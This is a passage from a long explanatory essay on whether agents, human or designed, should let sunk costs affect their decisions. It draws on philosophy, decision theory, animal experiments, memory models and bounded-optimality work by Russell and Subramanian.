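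Planning also becomes much harder. An unbiased agent can work backwards from the goal and give each stage a single value, regardless of how it got there. The sophisticated agent's choice at each stage depends on how much it has already spent, which varies by route. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that finding its best policy is at least as hard as counting the selections of objects that fit within a knapsack's weight limit, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method. Giving an agent a concern for past spending is therefore a strange way to save computation, unless the agent applies it without looking ahead.

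The agent's choice also depends on exactly what its utility function penalises. Suppose it dislikes wasted money, and counts money as wasted whether it quits or plays on and loses. After losing the first round, quitting wastes 3 dollars, for a penalty of 1. Playing again loses 67 cents on average and has a 2/3 chance of wasting 7 dollars, so its value is about −2.2 and the agent quits. Someone who strongly dislikes waste would often stop earlier than other people, because carrying on risks wasting more money.

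### Three defences of honouring sunk costs

Whether anyone *should* have a utility function like this is a separate question. Story (2022), in *Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, describes someone who has spent $400 on a concert ticket but is too tired to enjoy the concert. Many people would go even though they know they would have a better evening at home.

Nozick's defence is that honouring sunk costs can help people resist temptation. Someone who expects to feel like staying at home can buy the ticket early, so that having paid will push them to go. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) gives a slightly different version, in which people who know they will follow through are more careful about what they start. The sophisticated gambler is an example, although its caution also makes it turn down a profitable bet.

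The usual reply is that a reason to have a disposition isn't always a reason to act on it. According to Doody, Steele criticises Nozick largely on this ground. By the night of the concert, any benefit of being the sort of person who goes has either already come or was never going to. An agent whose preferences don't shift between buying the ticket and using it doesn't need the disposition at all, as in Hong and Zhao's model without present bias.

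A reputation for persistence can also be valuable, since people may be more willing to work with someone who doesn't give up. But this is a future benefit, so an ordinary expected utility calculation already includes it. Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, compares honouring sunk costs for this purpose to winning a game of Chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which works in the right circumstances but becomes a terrible strategy as soon as they change.

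The philosopher Thomas Kelly makes a bolder claim in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). Suppose that people have made great sacrifices for a worthwhile project they can no longer finish, and you can finish it for them. You can't undo their sacrifices, but by finishing the project you can ensure that those sacrifices helped to achieve something. Kelly calls this redeeming their efforts, and argues that it is reasonable to want to do so. For an agent who wants this, the value of finishing depends on the earlier sacrifices, so utility isn't additive and the past doesn't cancel in the proof.

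Weatherson finds Kelly's account interesting but thinks it needs a theory of which past actions deserve redeeming. His example is the baseball player Tony Clark, whom the Boston Red Sox kept playing long after it was clear that he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Nobody thinks the decision to sign him deserved redeeming. Doody adds that the account works best for people who were committed to an outcome from the start. Britain and France presumably wanted Concorde only if it made money. They were betting on a profit, and finishing the aircraft after losing that bet would not give them what they had wanted.

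Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, tries to draw the distinction that Weatherson asks for. He describes Jerry, a lawyer with a history of addiction who has two equally good job offers. One job is helping immigrants, and the other is helping young people, many of whom have problems with drugs or alcohol. Jerry would be just as happy and successful in either. Kauppinen thinks Jerry still has a reason to choose the second, because it would turn his worst years into a source of insight. He thinks this would be true even if Jerry took a pill that made him forget those years.

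On Kauppinen's view, a past investment is a sunk cost only if nothing you can do will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. Jerry's struggles don't meet this definition, but the price of a ticket does. If you buy a ticket for one band and someone then gives you a free ticket for a band you like more, using the first ticket won't make it a better purchase. Kauppinen agrees with economists that you should see the band you like more.

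But he points out that standard decision theory doesn't support this verdict. It requires only that preferences be coherent, and someone can coherently prefer "the worse band, and I used my ticket" to "the better band, and I wasted it". Calling that preference irrational requires the further claim that preferences need good reasons, which Kauppinen accepts. Someone who rejects that claim can still call the ticket-holder's tastes odd, but has no grounds for saying that the ticket-holder is making a mistake.

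Doody's defence, which rests on the wish to tell a flattering story about oneself, is mainly meant to explain why people honour some sunk costs and not others. People with tickets go to operas they no longer want to see, but nobody burns down their house to get some use out of their fire insurance, or feels pressure to wear an expensive rented raincoat on a sunny day. According to Doody, going to the opera hides the change of heart, whereas wearing the raincoat in the sunshine only draws attention to the failed prediction. In several studies, people were more likely to honour sunk costs when they felt responsible for the original mistake. This finding fits his account, although he admits that it also fits rival explanations.

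One objection is that such a person isn't honouring sunk costs. If unused opera tickets exploded, it would be sensible to go to the opera, but the reason would be to avoid the explosion. Doody replies that hardly anyone commits the fallacy if we define it narrowly enough to exclude every further motive, and that a definition broad enough to cover the familiar examples includes behaviour that isn't always irrational.

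Doody also concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone who mainly wants to make as much money as possible, so his defence doesn't apply to an agent whose utility function is profit. It might apply to an agent that has to cooperate with others, since he argues that even ideally rational agents could cooperate better if they cared about appearing reliable all the time, not only when they thought someone was watching. But this depends on observers having little evidence about how others make their decisions, and a designed agent that kept honest records could show its partners why it abandoned a project.

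### What coherence arguments establish

Nothing so far rules out a capable agent that cares about its past spending. Some AI safety researchers have argued that capable agents will end up with well-behaved preferences, whatever their designers intended, because others could exploit them otherwise. This is known as a coherence argument.

Suppose an agent prefers project A to project B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to move to a project that it prefers. Starting on C, it pays to move to B, then to A, then back to C. It now has the same project as before and three dollars less. An agent that maximises a utility function can't get into this loop, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself. The argument is that a capable agent will notice and avoid such losses, and so come to behave like a utility maximiser.

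Claims that an agent maximises expected utility usually rest on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent can compare any two gambles, has no loops in its preferences and meets two further conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function is only implicit in the agent's choices.

The theorem also doesn't show that the utility function is simple, because it applies however outcomes are defined. If outcomes are final bank balances, an agent with a quitting penalty violates the theorem's axioms, because it sometimes pays 10 to get 8. If outcomes are whole histories, the same agent can satisfy them, because "I lost 2 and finished" and "I lost nothing more and wasted 20" are different outcomes, which it can rank in either order. When outcomes are described in this much detail, an observer can fit a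 utility function to almost any behaviour, including that of the person who eats the more expensive dinner.

Coherence arguments do count against the naive gambler. A casino that knows about the gambler's bias can lure it in with a cheap first round, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to tobacco companies handing out free cigarettes. The gambler ends up following a plan it would have rejected at the outset. But if its utility function included the penalty for quitting while a round is still available, and it planned ahead correctly, it would refuse the first round. The naive gambler is exploitable because it fails to predict its own choices, and an agent can correct that while still caring about past spending.

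It is also unclear why an agent caught in a loop of trades should change. It dislikes losing three dollars, but it approved of every trade that led to the loss. Its preferences give it as much reason to accept the loss as to reject the trades. Developers and markets will plausibly get rid of agents that lose money, whatever the agents think of it. But that is a prediction about which agents will survive, and it favours agents that make money over agents that are merely coherent.

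Another objection is that an agent may not be able to compare every pair of options. Suppose it has no preference between a research job and a business job but doesn't regard them as exactly equal, so it would still have no preference if the research job paid 1,000 dollars less. It might swap the research job for the business job, then swap that for the lower-paid research job, and end up worse off than when it started. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. An agent that began with the business job could accept the lower-paid research job without breaking this rule. Two agents with the same preferences and options may therefore choose differently because of their pasts, which violates separability, even though nobody can exploit either of them.

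IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) summarises a related point about people, made by the researchers Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie. They suggest that people often have incomplete preferences, and that sticking to an earlier choice then gives them consistency and stability. This explains loyalty to a choice better than it explains why the amount spent should matter. The business school's own examples include the editor who kept buying John le Carré's novels before he had a bestseller, and Apple's failed Lisa computer, which led to the Macintosh. These are less convincing than the theory, because we remember them for eventually turning out well.

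Whether capable agents will have simple utility functions therefore depends on how people train and use them. Results are usually easier to score than conduct. A trading firm sees its profits every day, but it may take years to learn from a court that a trade was illegal. This pushes training towards functions that concern only outcomes. But companies don't want agents that pursue profit by any means, and restricting what an agent will consider needn't make it weak. Chess programs consider only legal moves and still beat every human. A firm that kept only its most profitable agents would probably eliminate those with a large $\lambda$, since it loses money, but rewarding agents for finishing whatever they started might well produce a large $\lambda$, and those agents could be just as coherent as the profitable ones.

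## When money already spent carries information about the future

The amount already spent on a project is often evidence about how the project will go. The proof that past spending cancels out of a decision assumes that it is not. An agent that has worked on a project for three years without finishing has learned something that a good forecast should take into account. Partly for this reason, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that letting sunk costs affect a decision is rational in a broad range of situations.

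The hazard rate is the chance that a project succeeds at the next step, given that it has not succeeded yet. According to a passage that Gwern quotes in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the size of past investment is bound to be irrelevant only in "the rather special case in which the hazard is exactly constant".

Here are three projects in which each attempt costs 1 and the first attempt has a 1/4 chance of success:

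- tossing two coins until both land heads;
- opening a door with a ring of four keys, exactly one of which fits;
- phoning an old friend whose number may be out of date, where there is an even chance that the number still works and, if it does, an even chance that the friend answers any given call.

| Failures so far | Coins: chance at next attempt | Keys: chance at next attempt | Keys: expected cost still to come | Phone: chance at next attempt |
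|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/18 |

With the coins, the agent should expect to need four more attempts however many have failed, so at every stage a prize is worth pursuing if it is above 4 and not if it is below. People don't always reason this way. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) reports that when Heath (1995) let people buy the same bet repeatedly until it paid off, they often stopped once their losses equalled the prize. The odds hadn't changed, so the losses gave them no new reason to stop.

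### Keys and phone calls

In the keys example, a prize of 2.2 does not justify starting, when the expected cost is 2.5, but it does justify continuing after one failure, when the remaining expected cost has fallen to 2. An agent might face this choice because the prize has dropped from 3 since it began, or because someone else tried the first key. It should continue in either case, because the failed key lowers the remaining expected cost regardless of who paid to try it.

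An agent that looked only one step ahead would get this wrong. The second key has a 1/3 chance of winning 2.2, which is worth about 0.73, but trying it costs 1. The attempt is worthwhile only because a failure would improve the odds for the remaining keys. To take this into account, let $h_n$ be the hazard rate after $n$ failures, $V$ the prize and $c$ the cost of an attempt. The value of being at that stage is then

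$$W_n = \max\{0,\; h_n V - c + (1-h_n)\,W_{n+1}\}.$$

If we work backwards from the last key, continuing is worth 1.2 after three failures, 0.7 after two and 0.2 after one. Trying the first key is worth −0.3, so the agent doesn't try any.

In a similar case from biology, Trivers suggested in 1972 that parents favour the offspring in which they have invested more. As Gwern's essay recounts, Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that an older offspring is the better choice because it needs less care from now on. The same explanation fits savannah sparrows, which defend their nests more fiercely as hatching approaches. Offspring that have received more care also need less in future, so watching the parents alone can't show which of the two they respond to.

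The phone calls work the other way. After one unanswered call, the probability that the number still works is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12} = \tfrac13,$$

so the next call has only a 1/6 chance of success. If reaching the friend is worth 5, the first call gains 5/4 − 1 = 0.25 on average. The second loses 1/6, and later calls are worse, so the agent should call once and then give up. Petroleum geologists seem to reason like this. In a survey by Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990), which Baliga and Ely describe, the geologists were less willing to continue exploring the more dry wells a project had already drilled.

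An explicit utility maximiser should therefore often respond to its past spending, though whether that spending should make it more or less willing to continue depends on the project. But an agent that calculates perfectly can still escalate if it is wrong about the hazard rate. Suppose it treats the phone number like the ring of keys, and so is certain of success by the fourth call. Each unanswered call makes it more confident that the next will succeed, so it makes all four if necessary. On average it loses about 0.59, while an agent that called only once would gain 0.25. The persistent agent's utility function has no term for past spending and its arithmetic is correct, yet most people watching it would accuse it of the sunk-cost fallacy.

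An experimenter could test for sunk-cost reasoning by changing what the past calls cost without changing what they revealed. Suppose one copy of the agent paid 1 for each unanswered call and another paid 10, but both now have the same amount of money and would pay the same for the next call. If the second copy is no more likely to call again, the agent's mistake is a bad forecast of whether the next call will be answered, rather than sunk-cost reasoning.

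### Large losses and short deadlines

McAfee and colleagues point out that a large past loss is also a reason to infer that a project's returns vary widely, which tends to make the option of continuing more valuable. Suppose a trader can pay 2 a month for a reliable report on whether a trade will succeed, and then trade only when the report is good. In a quiet market, the trade is equally likely to gain or lose 3, so the report is worth 1.5 and the trader should not buy it. In a volatile market, the trade is equally likely to gain or lose 20, so the report is worth 10. A trader who starts out not knowing which market this is should therefore stay after losing 20 but leave after losing 3. This doesn't always hold, because a large loss may also be a sign that the average return is poor.

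They also argue that as time runs out, an agent has less chance to recover the cost of trying something new. Suppose a worker earns 5 a week and could switch to a job that pays 8 a week after six unpaid weeks of training. With 20 weeks left, switching earns 8 × 14 = 112 and staying earns 100. With 12 weeks left, switching earns 48 and staying earns 60. Someone who started the old job yesterday with 12 weeks left should also stay, so the choice depends on the time remaining, even though it can look like loyalty that grows with time spent in the job.

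A limited budget works the same way as a deadline. An agent that has spent most of its budget may be unable to afford a better project, even if it would have chosen that project at the start. An observer who doesn't know about the deadline or the budget can easily mistake this behaviour for the sunk-cost effect.

### Waiting for food, videos and coffee

This problem affects some of the best-known evidence that animals honour sunk costs. In a 2018 study of rats, mice and humans by Sweis and colleagues, the rodents had a limited time to collect food from several "restaurants", each with its own flavour. At each restaurant the animal learned how long it would have to wait, and either accepted the offer or moved on. If it accepted, a countdown began, but it could still leave at any moment. *Mice learn to avoid regret*, which uses the same task, compares it to choosing a queue in a food court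 during a one-hour lunch break. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* describes the human version, in which people had 30 minutes to collect four-second video clips from four categories, and a download bar showed how long each clip would take.

The researchers compared occasions when the same waiting time remained. For example, a rat with ten seconds to go may have just accepted a ten-second offer, or it may have accepted a 25-second offer and already waited 15 seconds. In all three species, those that had waited longer were more likely to stay until the reward came, which looks like the sunk-cost effect.

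Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021) dispute this in a preprint, *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*. They imagine an economist who queues for coffee on her way to work. How much she wants the coffee varies from morning to morning and also while she queues, and she leaves if her motivation falls far enough. If she is still in the queue after a long time, she probably wanted the coffee badly from the start, so she is also more likely to stay to the end. Her time in the queue therefore predicts that she will get her coffee without causing her to stay.

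A small example shows how this affects the comparison of rats. Suppose a rat is equally likely to be keen or lukewarm, and ignores how long it has already waited. It always accepts a ten-second offer but accepts a 25-second offer only when keen. During the last ten seconds of any wait, a lukewarm rat leaves 20% of the time and a keen one 2% of the time. Among rats that have just accepted a ten-second offer, 89% will stay to the end, because half of them are lukewarm. Among those that have already waited 15 seconds of a 25-second offer, 98% will stay, because all of them are keen.

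The model in the preprint is a little more elaborate. On each trial the agent starts with a willingness to wait that varies randomly around 18 seconds. It accepts an offer if the wait is shorter than this. Each second after that, its willingness changes by a random amount, and it leaves if its willingness drops below the time remaining. Ott and colleagues simulated a million trials, and the agent showed the pattern that Sweis and colleagues had found. As in the data, the agent leaves mostly early in the wait, and the apparent sunk-cost effect grows with the time already waited, though the effect in the data grows somewhat faster.

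Ott and colleagues call their agent rational, but it is rational only in the sense that, at each moment, it acts on its current estimate of the value of waiting and gives no weight to the time already spent. Because its valuation is noisy, it can accept a guaranteed reward and then walk away from it without new information, which they acknowledge a perfect decision maker would not do. Many explicit utility maximisers that someone could build would behave in the same way. If a program's estimates vary from run to run, the runs on which it has spent most will be the most likely to continue, even if past spending has no influence on it.

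The preprint shows that this measurement can't establish a sunk-cost effect in rats, mice and humans, though they may still have it. Ott and colleagues propose a better test, in which the experimenter replaces the countdown at a random moment during the wait with a new one of random length, unrelated to the first. If subjects still stay more often after a longer wait, the time spent probably matters in itself. In their simulations, the apparent effect vanished under this procedure when the agent ignored the past, but it appeared when they made the agent's willingness to wait rise by one second for every second waited.

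The test depends on the subject valuing the new offer afresh. If rats that were keen on the food before the change are still keen afterwards, those that have waited longest will still be the keenest, and the original problem returns. Ott and colleagues recognise that any memory of the first offer could preserve part of the misleading correlation. They suggest removing the initial offer, so that subjects learn the length of the countdown only after a random wait.

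Sweis and colleagues also relied on their finding that time spent deciding whether to accept an offer had no such effect, though a statistical illusion might be expected to appear there too. Ott and colleagues reply that deciding and waiting probably involve different processes. Deciding for longer doesn't bring the reward any closer, whereas a subject that has accepted an offer hears tones that mark its progress. This reasonable reply weakens the experiment as evidence against the theory that people overextend a rule against waste. The experiment also no longer refutes Arkes and Ayton's claim that animals don't honour sunk costs.

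A later paper, *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, found that the pattern occurs mainly when the subject has accepted an offer that was bad by its own usual standards, and that it depends on how bad the offer was. This could mean that past spending matters most when someone is correcting a mistake. But the model by Ott and colleagues would seem to predict something similar, because its agent rarely leaves after accepting a good offer, and the pattern can't be detected without departures. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* had this problem. In its two tasks, people left on only 0.7% of the trials on which they had stepped up to wait, and only 62 of 296 participants ever left.

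The same kind of selection can distort studies outside the laboratory. Cichlid fish that have bred successfully fight predators harder, but Arkes and Ayton argue that those fish may be healthier. Baliga and Ely warn of the same problem in field experiments on people. If some customers buy a theatre subscription only at a discount, those who pay full price will on average be keener on the theatre, so they will attend more plays even if they don't care about getting their money's worth.

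### Inferring forgotten reasons from the price

In the examples so far, the agent knows everything relevant about its project, and only the observer is short of information. Baliga and Ely consider an agent that has forgotten why it started. Their model has two stages:

1. The agent estimates the value $X$ of a finished project and learns the cost $c_1$ of starting it. It starts or walks away.
2. If it started, it learns the cost $c_2$ of finishing. It finishes or abandons the project.

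If the agent remembers $X$, it should finish whenever $c_2$ is no greater than $X$, and $c_1$ is irrelevant. But suppose it remembers $c_1$ and has forgotten $X$. It can still reason that it would not have paid $c_1$ unless $X$ had been high enough to justify the expense. If $\bar X(c_1)$ is the lowest value at which it would have started, it should finish when

$$c_2 \le E\big[X \mid X \ge \bar X(c_1)\big].$$

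The agent is more selective about projects that cost more to start, so the ones it does start are better on average. It should therefore pay more to finish a project that was expensive to start. Baliga and Ely call this the Concorde effect.

Suppose $X$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Finishing usually costs 10, but one time in six it costs 70. The agent can work out both parts of its policy in advance:

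- If starting costs 10, it should start when $X$ is at least 22. The average value of the projects it starts is then 61, so it should abandon them if finishing costs 70.
- If starting costs 40, it should start when $X$ is at least 60. The average is then 80, so it should finish even at a cost of 70.

This policy sometimes leads to mistakes. If the higher finishing cost comes up, the agent will finish a project worth 65 that cost 40 to start, and lose 5. It will drop a project worth 90 that cost only 10 to start, and forgo a gain of 20. But no other policy does better on average for an agent with the same memory. Baliga and Ely also prove that the agent never has a reason to depart from the best policy halfway through. Unlike the person in Hong and Zhao's model, the agent has no present bias, and its later self uses information from an ordinary expense rather than one made merely to send a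 signal.

Baliga and Ely argue that people can remember a cost but forget the reason for it because actions leave evidence behind. A property developer has receipts for everything spent on a building, but may have only memories of what the building was supposed to earn. A PhD student deciding whether to stay another year knows exactly how long the degree has taken so far, but may have no record of why graduate school once seemed a good idea.

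Organisations lose knowledge when people leave. At one aerospace company, managers chose an engineer to become the in-house expert on a new technology, and then those managers moved on. When the technology became critical, nobody remembered that the company had an expert, so it began the process again. Baliga and Ely interpret Lou Gerstner's first moves at IBM in 1993 similarly. He kept to his predecessor's restructuring plan, perhaps because the plan preserved knowledge that was no longer available directly.

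The opposite effect arises if high initial costs suggest that later costs will be high. For example, a company that paid a great deal to drill a well may find that extracting the oil is expensive too. An agent that has forgotten its forecast should then be less willing to finish a project that was expensive to start. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect, after the practice of spreading past costs over the price of each unit a firm sells.

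Both effects can operate at once, and either can be stronger. In one example, the average value of a potential project is 1 divided by its starting cost, and the average cost of finishing is 1. The agent should pay at most about 6.2 to finish a project that cost 0.2 to start, but only 3.8 if it cost 0.4 to start, because the higher starting cost is mainly evidence that the project is worth less. The limit later rises again, to about 5.2 for a starting cost of 4 and 6.2 for a starting cost of 5. Very few projects that expensive are worth starting, so any that the agent did start must have looked exceptional.

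### An experiment on memory

Baliga and Ely tested the theory on 100 MBA students. A finished project was worth 7 or 12 points, starting it cost 1 or 6, and finishing it cost 1 or 10. A computer drew each number independently, with even odds. Each student began with 140 points, and about one in five received a dollar for every two points in their score.

To make the students forget each project's true value, the experimenters showed them two numbers and highlighted the correct one. Each student made all 20 decisions about starting projects before going back to decide which to finish. They then saw the two numbers and the starting cost again, but without the highlight. If the numbers were 7 and 12, the student had to remember which was right or work it out, whereas if both were 12 there was nothing to remember.

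The starting cost could help with this. A project worth 7 that cost 6 to start could at best break even, so a student who had paid 6 should infer that the project was worth 12, and pay 10 to finish it. A student who had paid 1 could infer nothing about the project's value, which was then 9.5 on average, too little to justify paying 10. The table shows how often the students finished when finishing cost 10.

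| | Starting cost 1 | Starting cost 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value known to be 12 | 90% (118 of 131) | 58% (46 of 80) |
| Value forgotten | 34% (71 of 210) | 43% (40 of 94) |

When the students knew the value, a higher sunk cost made them *less* likely to finish, by about 33 percentage points. This is a mistake, since paying 10 to receive 12 gains 2 points regardless of the start cost. The house buyer who won't renovate because the total would exceed the sale price makes a similar mistake. Here the total exceeds 12 when the start cost is 6, but not when it is 1. When the students had to rely on memory, a higher sunk cost made them more likely to finish.

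The reversal is uncertain, because the 9-point difference in the second row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Baliga and Ely get a statistically significant effect of 41 points by subtracting the 33-point effect in the other direction, which assumes that the students' tendency to add up costs was equally strong in both conditions. They also found that, among students who had always finished when they knew the value was 12, the completion rate was 18 points higher after the higher starting cost, but this difference falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.059). Of the 21 such students who faced both starting costs, nine finished more often after the higher cost, two finished less often and ten showed no difference.

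The experiment supports the claim that forgetting changes how people use sunk costs, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that people use sunk costs as the model recommends. A student who followed the model perfectly and remembered nothing else would have finished every forgotten project that cost 6 to start and none that cost 1. Students actually finished 43% and 34% of these projects, respectively.

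The model also doesn't predict the mistake in the first row, since the students had all the information they needed. Baliga and Ely suggest that people have learned from experience that a large sunk cost usually means a cost overrun, and that they apply this lesson even where it doesn't fit. An unfamiliar memory problem might then prompt them to switch to a different rule. Baliga and Ely acknowledge that this explanation goes well beyond their formal model and needs further experiments.

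### What it would take to store the reasons

A designed agent could avoid the problem by storing $X$. In the model it would then ignore the starting cost and finish whenever finishing was worth the money. In the example with values from 0 to 100, remembering $X$ raises the agent's average profit per project considered by 0.75 when projects cost 10 to start, but by only 0.10 when they cost 40, because the agent can already infer a good deal from having paid so much. Storing one number takes a computer almost no resources, so the agent should nearly always do it.

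The estimate $X$ makes the starting cost irrelevant only if it already reflects everything the agent knew, including what the starting cost revealed. Suppose an oil company records the revenue it expects from a field but not the extraction costs. If expensive drilling is a sign of expensive extraction, a high drilling bill should make the company more inclined to stop.

A note can also become out of date. Suppose a developer recorded that a building would be worth 80 when finished, and interest rates have since risen. The figure is of little use unless the developer also recorded how much of it depended on cheap borrowing. To revise an old estimate, an agent needs the assumptions behind it and a way to check which still hold. An AI agent that replaces the history of its work with a short summary may lose this information if the summary lists what it did but not why. It would then have to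 infer its reasons from its actions, which could make it less likely to stop the work, though only experiments can show whether that happens.

An agent that keeps its full reasons avoids this, but it has to find the relevant ones and work through them again each time it considers stopping. For a long project, that can take far more effort than storing them did. It is much quicker to infer from the price that there was a good reason, and this is sometimes the better method for an agent with little time to decide.

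## Why limited computation forces a designed agent to use shortcuts

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent with ten options at every step has 100,000 five-step plans to compare, and ten billion billion 19-step plans. This makes it hard for an agent with limited computation to calculate the expected value of each thing it could be doing, which is what the LessWrong commenter who thought a machine would not need sunk-cost reasoning expected it to do.

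*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) describes a former world champion who won a chess game with a combination 19 plies long while playing 19 other games at the same time. (A ply is a single move by one player.) Programs of the time that considered ten or more moves at each turn could look about five plies ahead. Considering ten moves at each turn for 19 plies would mean searching about ten billion billion positions. Stockfish, a leading chess program today, can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to its developers. At 500 million a second, that search would take more than 600 years.

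Some of this work is unnecessary. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can ignore the other replies. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the value of the best move. If the program happened to examine the best moves first, it would need to search only about 11 billion positions, which would take 22 seconds. But at twice the depth the search would take over 1,200 years, so at some depth the program has to skip positions that could affect its choice.

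Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent calculatively rational if it eventually returns the choice that would have been best when it started thinking. They remark that a chess program of this kind would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program that slow would lose every game by running out of time.

An agent with limited computation has to follow some rule without first checking whether the rule is worth following. This is true even if it tries to think only for as long as thinking is worthwhile, which the mathematician I. J. Good called type II rationality and defined as maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. Working out how long to think also takes thought, so the agent would have to decide how long to spend on that too, and so on without end. According to Russell and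 Subramanian, choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem.

### Satisficing and the value of computation

Herbert Simon, who introduced the study of bounded rationality, proposed satisficing. A satisficing agent searches only until it finds an option that meets a preset "aspiration level".

Suppose an agent can inspect as many projects as it likes, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and each inspection subtracts 2 from the value it ends up with. If it accepts only a project worth at least 95, it inspects 20 projects on average and ends up with an average of 97.5 − 40 = 57.5. If it accepts any project worth at least 50, it averages 75 − 4 = 71. The best minimum is 80, which yields an average of 90 − 10 = 80.

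The best aspiration level stays the same however long the search goes on. An agent that has spent 20 on ten disappointing projects should still accept the next project it finds that is worth 80. It would do worse on average if it held out for more to recover the 20. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that one can calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but object that this approach leaves the rest of the agent's design fixed.

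Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a more flexible rule based on the value of computation, which is the expected gain from further thinking before acting, minus the cost of that thinking. If $a_0$ is what the agent would do now and $a_c$ is what it would do after a computation $c$, then

$$VOC(c) = E[U(a_c)] - E[U(a_0)] - \text{cost}(c),$$

and the agent should carry out the computation only if this is positive.

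For example, suppose an agent's current project is worth 10 from now on. An alternative is worth 20 with probability 0.2 and 5 otherwise, which makes 8 on average. Without further thought, the agent stays and gets 10. If it first finds out what the alternative is worth, it switches one time in five and gets

$$0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 10 = 12$$

on average. Finding out therefore gains 2, and is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. If it costs 3, the agent should stay without looking, although one time in five it will miss a project worth twice as much.

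Past spending played no part in the agent's choice, though someone who later discovered the better project might accuse it of misplaced loyalty. If the current project were nearly finished and worth 15 from now on, the agent would gain only 1 by finding out about the alternative. Progress can therefore make an agent less willing to investigate alternatives.

The calculation assumes that the investigation settles the question. Most computations settle only part of it, and one that seems pointless alone may be worthwhile as the first of several. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes exact selection of computations as intractable and presents a program that learns to approximate it. The program uses the fact that the value of gathering more information lies between two simpler quantities, the gain from one more computation followed by an immediate choice and the gain from learning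 everything relevant.

### Judging the program instead of the choice

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating the agent's program instead of its individual choices. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its hardware can run would do better on average in the environments it will face:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that the machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, E)$ is the average utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in the environments $E$. No program can play perfect chess under tournament rules on an ordinary computer. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them gets the best results.

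They illustrate the idea with a machine that sorts mail and has to deal with each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds, and that the machine has three procedures for reading an address. (The run times and qualities below are from one of their examples.)

| Time needed | Quality of the answer | Chance of finishing in time | Average value |
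|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

The best program uses the five-second procedure, and running several procedures in sequence does no better. When the next letter arrives late, this program gives a worse answer than the machine could have given, but a program that did better on those letters would do worse overall.

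A designer can save an agent computation by working out a rule in advance. If the designer expected the agent to meet many alternatives like the one in the earlier calculation, they could work out the figure of 2 once and build in the rule "don't investigate if it costs more than 2". The agent would then need very little computation to decide whether to investigate.

In this framework, the utility function is part of the problem the designer has to solve. Russell and Subramanian say that an agent may represent the function explicitly but doesn't have to, so the best program for a given machine may not be an explicit utility maximiser. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed how a philosophy department might choose its PhD students, and Russell and Subramanian agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

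A designer still has to find the best program for a given machine. Russell and Subramanian prove that they can find it for simple machines like the mail sorter, but admit they can't yet name the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. Designers have limited computation too, so most real agents will use the best shortcuts their designers could find, which may not be the best possible.

### Human biases as a way to save effort

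In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose explaining human thinking as the optimal use of limited computational resources. Researchers using this approach work out the best strategy for a person, given the time and effort each step of thinking takes, and compare it with what people do. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) suggests that limited computation explains why people seem error-prone to psychologists but impressively capable to computer scientists.

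Anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to its starting number, is one bias that Lieder and colleagues derive in this way. *Pause before action* describes their model, in which a person considers one small change to the estimate after another and is more likely to accept a change if it leads to a more probable value. Each adjustment takes time, so it can be best to stop while the starting number still influences the estimate.

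As a simplified example, suppose the starting number is 100 too high, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error, and making an adjustment is as bad as an error of 4. Adjusting is worthwhile as long as the remaining error is above 20, so the person should stop after eight adjustments, when the estimate is still about 17 too high.

A machine that revised its forecasts in this way would have the same bias. If it began with an optimistic forecast for a project and then received bad news, it would still overrate the project, whether or not it had spent anything on it. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a related model in which a learner draws random samples before revising a prediction. When it draws only a few, it often repeats its previous prediction, because the new samples don't improve accuracy enough to change it. Both models can produce persistence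 that doesn't depend on how much the agent has spent.

Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts this approach as a way to study the mind but not as a standard of how people ought to think. The approach can also explain too much, because if researchers can choose how much effort to assume thinking takes after seeing how people behave, they can make many biases look like sensible ways to save effort. To show that the sunk-cost effect is a sensible way to save effort, they would have to measure the effort independently and show that keeping track of past spending saves enough of it to outweigh the mistakes it causes.

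### The horizon effect

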